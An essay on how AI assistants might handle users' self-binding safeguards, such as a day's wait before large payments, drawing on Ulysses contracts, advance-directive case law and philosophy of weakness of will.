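Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) recounts a psychiatric case from a 1982 article. A patient, J.S., had consented to join a trial of an experimental drug but later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyers decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once back on his usual antipsychotic medication, J.S. learned what had happened and begged for another chance.

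His regret is evidence about what he valued, but it doesn't show that the lawyers were wrong. Researchers normally have to let people leave a study whenever they like, and making exceptions for patients who had signed the right form would weaken that protection for everyone in a trial.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser raised a similar concern in 1982 about contracts that let a psychiatrist commit patients to an institution during a later episode, even if they refuse at the time. Drawing on her analysis, Schelling reports that such contracts touch on constitutional rights, from the right to travel to the ban on involuntary servitude. The choice that looks best for one patient can therefore conflict with principles that protect many others.

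These objections are mostly about locking people up. An assistant that holds a payment overnight leaves the user free to go anywhere and do almost anything else. But a company that can withhold customers' money for their own good has a worrying power, especially if it earns interest on the money it holds.

In 2008, the philosopher John Davis defended enforcing Ulysses contracts even against a competent refusal. He argued that people live with the consequences of a decision over time, so respecting their autonomy means letting them shape their circumstances over time, and giving them whatever they want now may not do that. This is a reason to give the earlier instruction some weight, but it doesn't show that the instruction should override the later refusal, because a patient who refuses treatment today may also be trying to shape the years ahead.

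Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, offer a reason to prefer the earlier decision. Competence comes in degrees, so a patient can meet the usual standard both when signing and when refusing, yet be less competent when refusing. This reason is too broad to serve as a general rule, because nearly everyone thinks more clearly on some days than on others, and a threshold exists so that people don't lose their say whenever they fall short of their best. But Standing and Lawlor are writing about people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before and know from experience what a relapse does to their judgment. A user who writes "I've done this three times and regretted it every time" has similar evidence, and the assistant should give that instruction more weight than one from a user who is only guessing.

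Many patients seem to want this kind of protection. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, 565 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder gave their views on self-binding directives. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favor, and 411 of the supporters explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Another 37 were ambivalent, mainly for practical reasons. The 65 who rejected the idea also gave practical objections, but some defended the validity of their thinking when unwell or raised human rights concerns. People who answer an online survey may not be typical, and approving of a directive is easier than living under one. Still, the result counts against the view that doctors invented self-binding for their own convenience.

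Dutch law has recognized self-binding declarations since 2008. Patients describe in advance the circumstances in which they want care despite their own resistance, and a court has to authorize the compulsory care. The patient thus names the cause, and somebody other than the patient or the treating doctor checks whether it is present. An assistant has no judge to call at 11 p.m., which is another reason to confine it to brief and reversible refusals. (Directives about dementia are harder still, since the patient may never again hold the view they signed.)

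### When the emergency is real

Suppose the TRANSFER user writes at 11 p.m. that their father has collapsed abroad and the hospital wants a $4,000 deposit before it will operate tonight. If this is true, most of the reasons for holding to the earlier instruction no longer apply. The request comes from an emergency rather than haste, the user almost certainly wasn't thinking of hospitals when they set the rule, and the harm from refusing couldn't be undone tomorrow.

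In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered promises that nobody can revise even though circumstances have materially changed. He expected most people to say that the promiser should do what they sincerely think the other person would have intended. The TRANSFER user is available, but the rule calls their current judgment into question, so it makes sense to ask what they would have said a week ago. Hardly anyone would answer, "Let my father wait." If the assistant pays, it follows the earlier instruction as the user meant it and doesn't have to decide that the later self outranks the earlier one.

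An unforeseen event weakens the earlier instruction only if it gives the user a different kind of reason from those they were guarding against. The user didn't foresee the particular watch that is on sale until midnight, but a day's wait is meant for tempting offers with deadlines.

A fraudster would also tell the user to say "the hospital needs the money tonight", and a user looking for an excuse could easily think of it. If the assistant lifted the wait whenever someone mentioned an emergency, anyone could avoid the wait by claiming one. Schelling recognized that people who had their driving licenses revoked at their own request may one day need to drive, but that any way out has to be hard to abuse. For contracts that allow someone to be confined, he proposed an inspection to find out what the person is screaming about, with the contract remaining in force if the person only wants cigarettes.

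The assistant can check the story itself by looking up the hospital's number independently and helping the user call it. It can also pay the hospital directly instead of an individual's account. If there is no time to check, it should pay unless there are other signs of fraud, because paying on a false story loses $4,000, while waiting on a true one could lead to a death. The same reasoning wouldn't justify skipping the wait to avoid a $30 late fee.

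### Strong preferences and binding instructions

To bind themselves, users have to mention the later request they want the assistant to refuse. Strong wording isn't enough, because people often use it only to show how much they care at the time. A user who writes "Never, ever send more than $500" expresses a firm wish about payments but hasn't said what the assistant should do if they later ask it to send more. Adding "even if I insist" would tell the assistant to keep to the limit.

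| What the user writes | How the assistant should read it |
|---|---|
| "Please NEVER send more than $500 at once!" | A strong preference, which a clear later request lifts |
| "Never send more than $500 without a day's wait, even if I insist" | Self-binding, though the cause is left to guesswork |
| "I overspend late at night. Hold anything over $500 for a day, whatever I say, except medical bills" | Self-binding, with a cause, a time limit and an exception |
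| "Ignore everything I tell you about money from now on" | Too broad to bind, since it would leave the user no way to correct anything |

The assistant can clear up most doubts when the user gives the instruction. It could reply, "If you ask me some night to skip the wait, I'll refuse until the next night. Is that what you want, and are there any exceptions?" A user who was only being emphatic will say so.

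The assistant also has to be honest about what it will do. If it follows OpenAI's default, it will follow a later, explicit message over the earlier instruction. If it answers the TRANSFER instruction with "Understood", the user may rely on a protection that doesn't exist and not set a limit with the bank. The assistant should explain that a message in the chat can undo the rule and point the user to a setting that is harder to undo, if there is one.

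A few people already build firmer settings for themselves. In *Stopping myself from mistreating AI models*, Stafforini describes two restraints on his use of Claude Code and Codex. He thinks current models are probably not sentient, but he doesn't want to abuse them in case they are, and he doesn't trust himself to remember this when a model's mistake makes him angry. The first restraint is a written rule that the agents should point out abusive language and ask him to rephrase, but accept blunt criticism of their work. The second is a script, known as a hook, that scans each prompt before it reaches the model. It blocks the first abusive prompt in a session and, after a second, locks the session until he types "I commit to a civil reset."

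An angry user could try to talk an agent out of the written rule, but arguing would not affect the hook, which only matches word patterns. The hook also fits the argument for holding firm unusually well. Stafforini set it up while calm and named anger as the cause. It checks for insults, which are easier to detect than moods, and if it blocks a harmless prompt, he loses only a few seconds. The reset phrase suits anger because typing it gives him a moment to cool down. It would do little for the TRANSFER user, who would type any phrase to get the money sent.

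### Reasons to keep options open

None of this means that assistants should encourage people to bind themselves. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that most theories of promise and contract are too optimistic about long commitments. People keep revising their values and plans, so a long commitment serves older values at the expense of newer ones. Bagchi regards this fickleness as a valuable feature of moral life that conflicts with other moral interests. Courts seem to share some of this unease. They generally enforce contracts that people regret, but *Binding Future Selves* (2014) notes that courts have hesitated to do so in matters of great personal significance.

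*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), an economics paper, models this trade-off for people deciding how much to spend and how much to save. They expect to learn more about their needs, which makes flexibility valuable, but they also expect temptation, which makes commitment valuable. In the model, the best scheme always includes a minimum level of savings. Under some conditions it needs nothing else, so people can respond to what they learn as they like once they have saved the minimum. TRANSFER is similar, since the user may spend freely up to $500 and faces a wait only above that. A rule that fixed every payment in advance would give up far more flexibility.

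How many people want to bind themselves probably depends on what they are unsure about. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offered 357 people a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favorite drink. They could choose at once or wait a week and learn more about the website first. In one group, waiting reduced either voucher by $1, and 17 of 118 people (14.4%) waited anyway. In another, choosing at once cost $1, and 12 of 120 (10%) paid it to commit to the voucher that kept their details private.

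Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than precommitment, but the evidence is weak. A gap of four percentage points between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. Cofone gives more weight to the finding that 61% waited when choosing immediately cost $1, compared with 22% when neither option cost anything, but the 61% earned an extra dollar by waiting. When waiting was free, 78% chose immediately, although they could have waited and had more information. In the group that had to pay to choose immediately, another 35 people gave up $1 to take the public voucher. They can't have been protecting their privacy against temptation, so some of the 12 may also have simply wanted to finish.

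The distinction behind the experiment is still useful for safeguards. Someone who has overspent at midnight for years knows the temptation and has good reason to bind themselves. But a user who has just started letting an assistant pay their bills doesn't yet know which payments will be urgent, and may set the limit far too low. An assistant could offer that user a waiting rule that lapses after a month unless they renew it. By then they would have seen which payments the rule delayed and whether they were glad of it.

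## Revoking an advance directive

An advance directive is medicine's version of the standing safeguard. In it, a competent adult states which treatments they want or refuse in case they later lose capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it comes up. A typical directive refuses resuscitation or blood transfusions. Doctors turn to it only when its author can no longer explain it, which may be twenty years after it was written.

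Lawmakers have to decide what can revoke an advance directive. People need to be able to cancel a directive they no longer agree with, but if anything counted as revocation, relatives and doctors who disliked a directive could always find an excuse to ignore it.

### Withdrawal in England and Wales

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, in everyday language if they like. Nobody can use a directive to demand treatment. A valid refusal that fits the situation has the same force as one made at the time, but only while the patient lacks capacity. In *Re PW*, a case about an elderly woman's refusal of blood, the judge Poole (2021) wrote that someone who can still decide is "not at all bound by their advance decision".

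An advance directive is easier to withdraw than to make. A person refusing life-sustaining treatment has to put the refusal in writing, state that it applies even if their life is at risk, and sign it in front of a witness, but they can withdraw it just by saying so. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* confirm that withdrawal can be "by any means". The formalities apply again if someone changes a directive to refuse life-sustaining treatment, so the stricter requirements cover the more dangerous change.

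A directive can also stop applying in other ways.

| What happens | Does the person need capacity at the time? | Formalities |
|---|---|---|
| The person withdraws the directive | Yes | None |
| The person gives someone else legal power to decide about the same treatment | Yes | A lasting power of attorney |
| The person does anything else "clearly inconsistent" with the directive remaining their fixed decision | Disputed, though Poole held that they don't | None |
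| Circumstances arise that the person didn't foresee and that would have changed the decision | Doesn't arise, because the person does nothing | None, but there must be reasonable grounds for believing it |

English advance directives can run indefinitely, though French ones used to lapse after three years, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012). An updated version of the same paper (Ruck Keene, 2026) describes a case in which an expiry date caused trouble. A man with motor neurone disease, who could communicate only by moving his eyes, had refused further life support from the point when he could no longer communicate. A professional filled in a form for him and entered a date in a box marked "valid until" without discussing it with him. The dispute over the form reached court a few days before that date. The judge found that the man had never agreed to a time limit,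 so the refusal stood. Had the date applied, he would have lost the refusal while still conscious and unable to make another. An assistant that offers a safeguard with an expiry date, such as a one-month trial of a waiting rule, should likewise make sure that the user chose the date.

### *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*

English judges had worked out most of these rules before Parliament wrote them down, notably in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003). The patient, a young woman known as AE, had been a Jehovah's Witness, a faith that taught its members to refuse blood transfusions. She had signed a detailed, witnessed form refusing blood in absolute and irrevocable terms. About two years later, she needed a transfusion to save her life. By then she was engaged to a Muslim and had turned to Islam, but she had never withdrawn the form. Her father asked the High Court to declare that doctors could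 give her blood, and the judge, Munby, agreed.

Munby first rejected the idea that the form could be irrevocable. A directive expresses a person's right to decide for themselves, so "an irrevocable advance directive is a contradiction in terms". Munby compared signing such a directive to selling oneself into slavery, and also rejected any condition that makes revocation harder, such as a clause keeping the directive in force until its author revokes it in writing. People can become locked into a directive when they can no longer decide or express any wish, but only because nobody is left who could revoke it.

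AE had not said that she revoked the form, but Munby held that she had done so by leaving the faith, because her refusal depended on it. The *Explanatory Notes* to the later statute also use a former Jehovah's Witness to illustrate inconsistent conduct.

Munby added that the result would be the same even if this was wrong, because there was at least considerable doubt about whether the refusal still applied, and courts should resolve such doubt in favor of preserving life. Anyone relying on a directive had to prove that it was still valid, with "clear and convincing" evidence when life was at stake. To challenge an undisputed directive, a person only had to point to something suggesting it might have lapsed, such as the patient's words, conduct or changed circumstances.

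Heywood (2014), in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, objects that this amounts to presuming directives invalid. AE's form was recent, thorough and witnessed, and Heywood asks what more she could have done. Her father, who challenged the directive, needed only to raise some doubt in the judge's mind. Heywood suggests that once someone shows a directive exists, the challenger should have to prove it has lapsed.

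This criticism of the general rule is convincing, but less so in AE's case, because giving up the religion behind a religious refusal raises much more than a slight doubt. The law has also moved closer to Heywood's position. Ruck Keene explains that the higher courts have since rejected the idea that graver matters need stronger proof, so the ordinary test of what is more likely than not applies even when life is at stake. In *Re PW*, Poole put the burden of proof on the hospital that wanted to set the directive aside. Suspicion alone isn't enough to delay acting on a directive either. In a 2025 case published by The National Archives, a patient's relatives argued that his living will was forged or that someone had unduly influenced him to sign it. Poole, who also heard that case, required anyone raising such doubts to give reasonable grounds.

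The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* still lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment while a court decides. This keeps the patient alive, but it can also do harm. Ruck Keene describes the case of Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed artificially for 22 months against her directive. The hospital trust later paid her family £45,000.

Ruck Keene also discusses a clause much like "even if I insist". E, a 32-year-old woman with extremely severe anorexia, had written that if she behaved in a way that seemed contrary to her directive, nobody should take this as a change of decision. The judge doubted that she had capacity when she signed, but would have held the clause invalid even if she had. According to Ruck Keene, a court can strike out such a clause and keep the rest of the directive. Under the same approach, the TRANSFER user would keep the $500 limit and the day's wait, but could cancel both at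 11 p.m.

### Contradicting a directive after losing capacity

Munby left open what should happen to a patient in the "twilight", who can no longer make the decision but can still express wishes about it. *Re PW* concerned such a patient. Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease, came into hospital vomiting blood in September 2021. In 2001 she had signed a directive that refused blood "under any and all circumstances" and was to remain in force until she revoked it in writing. Her children, who were hostile to the denomination, had never heard of the directive.

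At 3 p.m., a geriatrician asked Mrs W whether she would accept a transfusion if she might die without it. She said she would, provided the blood was free from disease. Half an hour later she refused, saying she had made her peace with Jehovah. The hospital applied to the court that evening, and Poole heard the case by telephone from 11:45 p.m. until 3:25 a.m.

Poole found that Mrs W lacked capacity but that her directive was no longer valid. In 2020 she had given her children authority over most of her medical care without mentioning blood, although her directive covered transfusions of every kind. Earlier in 2021 she had insisted that staff remove a mistaken "do not resuscitate" notice, again without mentioning blood. Poole also gave some weight to what she had said at three o'clock, because she seemed to be thinking it through, whereas her later refusal sounded formulaic. On Poole's reading,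 what a person says or does after losing capacity can count, but any inconsistency with the directive must be clear, and courts "should not strain" to find it.

The decision doesn't establish that one confused remark can revoke a directive, since Mrs W presumably had capacity when she appointed her children. In an earlier case, a judge thought a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment would not have been enough to revoke a directive.

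Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, had argued for a stricter reading. The two other acts that invalidate a directive, withdrawing it and appointing an attorney, both require capacity, and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in line with the items before it. People also make directives for a time when they can't decide. If anything they say during that time can cancel the directive, it fails when they need it. Christie therefore wanted Parliament to add the words "while they retained capacity". But as Ruck Keene points out, that rule could oblige doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it.

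### American rules for a mental-health crisis

Some American patients write mental-health directives to stop themselves from refusing treatment during an episode. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states to adopt, addressed this in its 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act. Under the act, a person with capacity can ordinarily revoke an instruction by any act that clearly shows they intend to, including telling a health professional. But someone making a mental-health directive can specify a psychiatric or psychological event during which they may not revoke it. Such a directive needs its own document and two witnesses, who attest that the person understood it and signed voluntarily.

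Under Washington State's 2003 statute on mental-health directives, a person with capacity can revoke a directive by a written statement, but a person without capacity can revoke it only if they chose to keep that power when signing. The restriction in the uniform act depends instead on whether the event the patient named is happening. This requires patients to predict the kind of crisis in advance, but it may avoid an argument about capacity during the crisis.

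The Washington statute also lets a patient with capacity accept treatment that the directive refuses, which waives that provision without revoking it. The same distinction would suit assistants well, since a TRANSFER user could skip the wait once and still have it in place the next time.

English law has no equivalent clause for the directives described above. The difference is partly one of purpose. Enforcing a form like AE's could kill the patient, whereas enforcing a mental-health directive usually means giving the patient treatment they asked for. The American clauses can still cause harm, because psychiatric drugs have serious side effects and a ward confines the patient. But the patient will normally recover enough to rewrite the directive, whereas AE would not have recovered if the doctors had followed hers.

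### Margo's two sets of interests

A person with dementia may never regain the capacity to confirm or revoke their directive. Philosophers have debated this problem through the case of Margo, a patient Andrew Firlik described in a medical journal in 1991. She was in her fifties and had dementia. She said she enjoyed reading, though her bookmark moved at random. She painted the same picture over and over, and she clearly enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches.

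In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now had an infection that antibiotics would cure. Should her doctors let her die?

Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. As Heywood explains the argument, people have experiential interests in enjoying what they do, and critical interests in living by their own idea of a good life. Margo still has experiential interests, but only her earlier self could form a view about her life as a whole, including the years with dementia. Dworkin held that critical interests matter more, so the earlier decision governs, a principle he called precedent autonomy. On this view, Margo's contentment can't revoke the directive because she can no longer make a new autonomous choice.

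The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disputes the idea that a life is a planned story. Many people take things as they come, and revise their goals and their idea of well-being after a setback. Someone who writes a directive also misses the conversation in which they would normally get new information, so Dresser calls deciding in advance an "incomplete form of self-determination". On this view, doctors should give great weight to the interests Margo has now. Dresser also draws on Parfit's account of later selves, which suggests that the earlier Margo may be too weakly connected to the present one to decide for her. But the case for treating her doesn't depend on this. Christie cites John Robertson's view that the patient is still the same person but has different interests.

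Dworkin's position has an uncomfortable result, since a contented woman dies of a curable infection for the sake of values she no longer has. Dresser's has a drawback too, because if present comfort always came first, a committed Jehovah's Witness could lose control over blood transfusions as soon as dementia set in. But the two views conflict less often than these cases suggest. An unconscious patient has no present enjoyment for a directive to cut short, so someone who sides with Dresser about Margo can still follow most directives.

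In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed with both sides. Dworkin assumed that people with dementia lose their critical interests when they can no longer see their lives as a whole. Jaworska replied that people can value things without seeing their lives that way. In her view, a person values something, rather than just wanting it, if they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it or if their self-respect depends on it. For example, a man who can't remember what he did this morning may be proud of helping with a research project and ashamed at the thought of letting the researchers down. He may need other people to work out how he can help, but the values are still his own. Jaworska thought this was enough to give his present wishes authority, so that more than his comfort matters.

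This makes the dispute partly a question of fact about each patient. A doctor can't tell from the diagnosis whether Margo's painting is a pleasant habit or something she values. This view also fits *Re PW* quite well, as Poole tried to judge from what Mrs W said whether she was thinking or reciting. But the example shows that such judgments can be unreliable. A devout person may use a well-worn phrase because it says exactly what they believe, and "I have made my peace with Jehovah" could have been the most deeply felt thing Mrs W said that day.

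### The Dutch ruling of 2020

Dutch law allows a doctor to perform euthanasia on the basis of an earlier written request if the patient can no longer express their will. In 2016 a doctor did so for a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it wasn't yet time. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She tried to get up while the doctor was injecting the drugs, and her family held her down.

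A court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019, and in April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia from someone with advanced dementia if the request covers that situation and the other legal conditions are met. When interpreting the request, the doctor may look beyond its literal words to what the patient intended. The patient's later words or behavior may show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind. But the doctor does not have to ask her to confirm the request if she can no longer understand the question.

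The court thus treated contrary signs mainly as evidence of whether the request applied, whereas Poole allowed them to end a directive outright. One might have expected the reverse, because the patient dies if a Dutch doctor wrongly dismisses a contrary sign, whereas an English court that wrongly finds a directive has lapsed exposes the patient to treatment they had refused.

The wording of the request is also a problem, because "when I think the time is right" leaves the judgment to the person who wrote it, as does the release condition in INBOX, "until I say so". If she could no longer make that judgment, the condition could arguably never be met. The courts read the request as a whole and decided that she had also meant it to cover advanced dementia. They may have been right about her intentions, but an assistant shouldn't treat this as a model, because it can ask a user who has written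 "until I say so" and has not said so.

### What carries over to an assistant

Most of these cases center on lost capacity, which usually isn't an issue when someone is using an AI assistant. An advance directive takes effect when the person who wrote it can't decide, but the TRANSFER user usually can. Under English law, a competent patient's latest decision always overrides earlier ones, which supports OpenAI's default of following the later instruction, not the user's earlier "even if I insist". Anyone defending a self-binding instruction has to rely on mental-health directives instead, and even those apply only in a crisis the patient has described or after the patient has lost capacity.

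An assistant would be a poor judge of capacity. The geriatrician in *Re PW* interviewed Mrs W twice in person, wrote that on balance she had capacity, then changed his mind after thinking it over. An assistant that had only a short message to judge from would be wrong more often, and its users would have no court to appeal to.

The principle that revocation should be easy applies much better to AI assistants. Users shouldn't need a special phrase to drop an ordinary safeguard, and an assistant that accepted only the exact words "I revoke my instruction" would be as unreasonable as the clause in AE's form. Requiring users to lift a safeguard in a settings menu is easier to justify than that clause, because a user who has to open a menu usually loses only a minute, while Munby was dealing with patients who might be too ill to write and who could die if nobody listened.

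A day's wait is also milder than the irrevocable directive that Munby compared to slavery. The TRANSFER user can cancel the rule tonight, and the cancellation takes effect tomorrow. English law would not allow even that delay for a patient who needs blood, because tomorrow may be too late, but most payments can wait a day.

Revocation by conduct also applies to AI assistants, but in a weaker form. Suppose a user tells a shopping assistant, "never order anything with alcohol in it, I'm pregnant", and 18 months later asks it to plan the baby's first birthday party. The reason for the rule has gone, much as AE's reason for refusing blood had. Or suppose the TRANSFER user has sent five large payments through the bank's own app without waiting. That looks inconsistent with the wait being a fixed decision, though they may have set the rule only for payments made through the assistant. Courts infer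 revocation from conduct because they often can't ask the patient. Since the assistant can ask the user, it should respond to such conduct by asking whether they still want the rule, and keep to the rule until they answer.

The preference for the reversible outcome carries over too, but it usually favors keeping the safeguard. In *HE*, ending the directive led to treatment, which kept AE alive to decide again, so making revocation easy was also the cautious choice. Doubt about whether a patient has revoked a directive is therefore a reason to treat it as ended. Lifting a safeguard usually frees the assistant to do something it can't undo, such as erasing mail or sending money, so doubt about whether the user has lifted it is normally a reason to keep it.

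The direction changes again when keeping the safeguard would do the permanent harm, as when the TRANSFER user's father needs an operation tonight. The assistant therefore has to compare the harm of wrongly keeping the safeguard with the harm of wrongly dropping it, and can't assume that the more restrictive course is always safer.

The medical comparison fits a few users closely. Someone with an early diagnosis of Alzheimer's might tell an assistant, "don't pay anyone new unless my daughter agrees, even if I later tell you it's fine". Like someone writing an advance directive, they are preparing for a loss of capacity. Dworkin and Dresser would probably both support this rule in most cases, because losing savings to a swindler would harm the user's present interests and defeat their earlier plans. Dworkin and Dresser would disagree about a contented user who wanted to give $50 to a new friend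 at the day center. The daughter can visit, meet the friend and see how much the gift matters to her parent, so the assistant should pass that question to her.

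## Telling a change of mind from weakness of will

A user who asks an assistant to drop a safeguard may have changed their mind, or they may be giving in to the temptation they set it up to resist. A considered change of mind rests on reasons or experience, and the person would stand by it on reflection. Someone who gives in out of weakness of will often regrets it by the next morning. In TRANSFER, both kinds of user would write the same message, "forget the wait, send $4,000 now".

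Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls a general version of this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. It concerns personalized AI advisers that would help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would model both who the user is and who they want to become, and would give advice meant to bring the two closer. But people change their minds about who they want to become. If the adviser always adopts the user's latest values ("chasing the horizon"), it will go along with every lapse, but if it keeps to the values the user started with ("dropping anchor"), it will hold them to ideals they have outgrown.

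Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered. The adviser mentions the user's wish to be a vegetarian, and the user replies that they don't identify with that at all. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- **Faulty record.** The adviser misunderstood the user's values or recorded them too crudely.
- **Real change.** The record was right, but the user's values have since changed.
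- **Weakness of will or self-ignorance.** The user still holds the value and denies it, perhaps to excuse a lapse.

If the user is honest and knows their own mind, their wording shows whether the record was wrong ("I never cared about that") or they have really changed their mind ("I no longer care about that"). But a user who is making excuses will also say one of these things, and may believe it.

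Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user. It would ask whether they used to hold the value, what they were thinking and feeling when it gave its advice, and whether they had ever met a similar demand before. It would ask more of the user if a change is "abrupt, significant, and under-motivated" than if it is small and clearly explained. The user has to show that their values have changed but doesn't have to defend the new ones. If the answers don't settle this, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

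This works better for an adviser than for an assistant that controls a bank account. Lang wants the adviser to hold people accountable without vetoing what they do, and an adviser that refuses to update its model doesn't stop anyone from eating the meat. If the assistant in TRANSFER refuses to accept that the user has changed their mind, however, the money stays where it is. The request is also abrupt, significant and unexplained, so it meets Lang's description of a suspicious change, but so would a request from someone typing in a hurry during a real emergency.

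### Whose preference is it?

Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a preference is really a person's own. Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. Roughly, a desire is fully a person's own if they want it to be the one they act on. By this test, a TRANSFER user who types "forget the wait" while wishing they could stop is acting on a desire that is not fully their own.

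The test is less helpful if the user is delighted with the purchase and now thinks the rule was silly, because their higher-order desire has changed along with the desire to pay. Gary Watson made a related objection in 1975, arguing that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so its higher rank doesn't explain why it should settle what the person really wants.

John Christman proposed in 1991 that we judge a preference by how it arose. It is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Nothing may have impaired their ability to reflect, and they must not be deceiving themselves. The TRANSFER user will probably be happy with how they came to want this car if they spent two weeks comparing used cars, but maybe not if the wish came from three drinks and a countdown clock on a shop's website. An assistant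 can't observe what the user would think after calm reflection, but a day's wait comes close to Christman's test because it lets the user look back once the drinks have worn off.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), on which Lang relies, is about people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, circumstances keep a person from satisfying two compatible desires, like a visitor with one free day who wants both to hike and to hear a concert. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires themselves oppose each other, as when someone who believes the pleasure of eating meat should count for nothing still wants it. Callard thinks people can resolve the first kind by deliberating but not the second, and that weakness of will occurs only in the second. So if the TRANSFER user has to choose between keeping their savings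 and paying a brother's rent, they may simply be weighing two things they care about.

Callard also explains why a rule can feel pointless to someone who still wants it. Someone learning to be careful with money can't yet see the full value of it, so a user who says at 11 p.m. that the wait makes no sense may still hold the aim behind it. But the new desire can also be the start of a change for the better. Lang gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that helping him is wrong. A habitual miser who suddenly wants to send $4,000 to a friend in trouble may be breaking the rule because they are becoming more generous. For this reason, Lang would have the adviser support the user's settled outlook by default but let the user challenge it.

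L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with larger changes. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about, so they can't properly judge beforehand the life they would have afterwards. An ordinary evening's shopping doesn't change people in this way, so Paul's account gives little support to the TRANSFER user who set the rule last week. Her account would matter more if the user had set the rule before becoming a parent or recovering from a gambling addiction, because they would have known little then about the life the rule now governs. Even so, a transformation can be for the worse, and Paul's account doesn't settle which self an assistant should prefer.

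Christman's test suits TRANSFER best, because haste and drink are faults in how a wish arises and can compromise even a sensible purchase. But all of these accounts depend on facts about the user's inner life, which the assistant learns mainly from the user, and temptation can make even an honest user's report unreliable.

### When temptation changes the judgment

Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, though people usually treat them as the same thing. Holton defines a resolution as an intention meant to withstand desires that the person expects to have later, and weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. Someone who has repeatedly vowed to give up meat and keeps ordering steak is therefore weak-willed. Someone who is convinced that they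 should give it up, but has never intended to, is akratic instead, because they have made no resolution to revise.

Holton has since grown less sure that this definition matches what ordinary speakers mean by "weakness of will", as Stroud and Svirsky (2025) point out in *Notes to Weakness of Will*. The definition still suits standing safeguards, because the TRANSFER user made something like a resolution and then asked an assistant to uphold it.

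The word "unreasonable" matters because sticking to a resolution can be mere stubbornness. Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If the thirst after a day is far worse than expected, it would be silly to go on for such a trivial reason. It can also be reasonable to reconsider a resolution when circumstances prevent it from serving its purpose. Someone who drops a resolution because they now think it rested on a false premise isn't weak-willed, even if their new belief is unreasonable, unless that belief is a rationalization produced by the temptation.

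That exception causes the trouble. Holton says temptation can defeat a resolution by overwhelming a person's judgment, by moving them to act before they judge at all, or by corrupting their judgment. In the last case, they do what they now think best, although they would have thought otherwise when calmer. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, calls this "judgment shift" and treats it as typical of ordinary temptation. Addicts, by contrast, often give in while still judging that they shouldn't.

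Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, described in Metapsychology's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. Children could have a less preferred sweet immediately or wait for the one they liked more. When the two were close in value, children who were especially tempted to stop waiting came to think less of the sweet they had originally preferred. They still didn't rank it below the other, so the experiment shows a shift in judgment but not a reversal. Choosing between sweets is also very different from deciding on a $4,000 payment. Still, most people will recognize the experience of deciding that a diet is too strict when they are tempted to break it.

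If this is right, conversation is a poor way to test whether a user's change of mind is considered. A user whose judgment has shifted will sincerely report that they have thought about the rule and no longer agree with it. Lang suggests that inner conflict, or a sense of having betrayed one's own principles, is evidence of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value is evidence of a real change. But when the shift is complete, the user may feel no conflict until the next day, so the more completely temptation has changed their judgment, the more convincing their answers will be. A user who writes "I know I shouldn't, but send it" will fail the test, although they understand their situation better than the user who feels no conflict.

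Some users with good reasons will also fail to explain them. Lang accepts that people can't always say why they feel differently today. An assistant that relied on explanations would favor articulate users, and anyone who used it for long would learn which explanations it accepts.

Questions may also help cause the change the assistant is trying to detect. Holton distinguishes revising a resolution, which means changing it, from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while deciding whether to change it. Under strong temptation, reconsidering easily turns into revising. Holton compares it to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water, and sees willpower as mostly the ability to refuse to reconsider. An assistant that asks "Why do you no longer want the wait?" invites the user to build a case against the wait while temptation is strong.

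Holton thinks people can safely remind themselves of a resolution without reopening it, though even reminders have risks. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could ring a bell for one cookie or wait for an adult to return and get two. Those who could see the reward were far worse at waiting, and many who succeeded distracted themselves by singing or covering their eyes. Karniol and Miller found that thinking about the benefits of holding out could make people more likely to give in, unless those benefits were much larger than the immediate reward. So an assistant that praises saving may do more harm than one that just says when the payment can go through.

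### Is it rational to refuse to reconsider?

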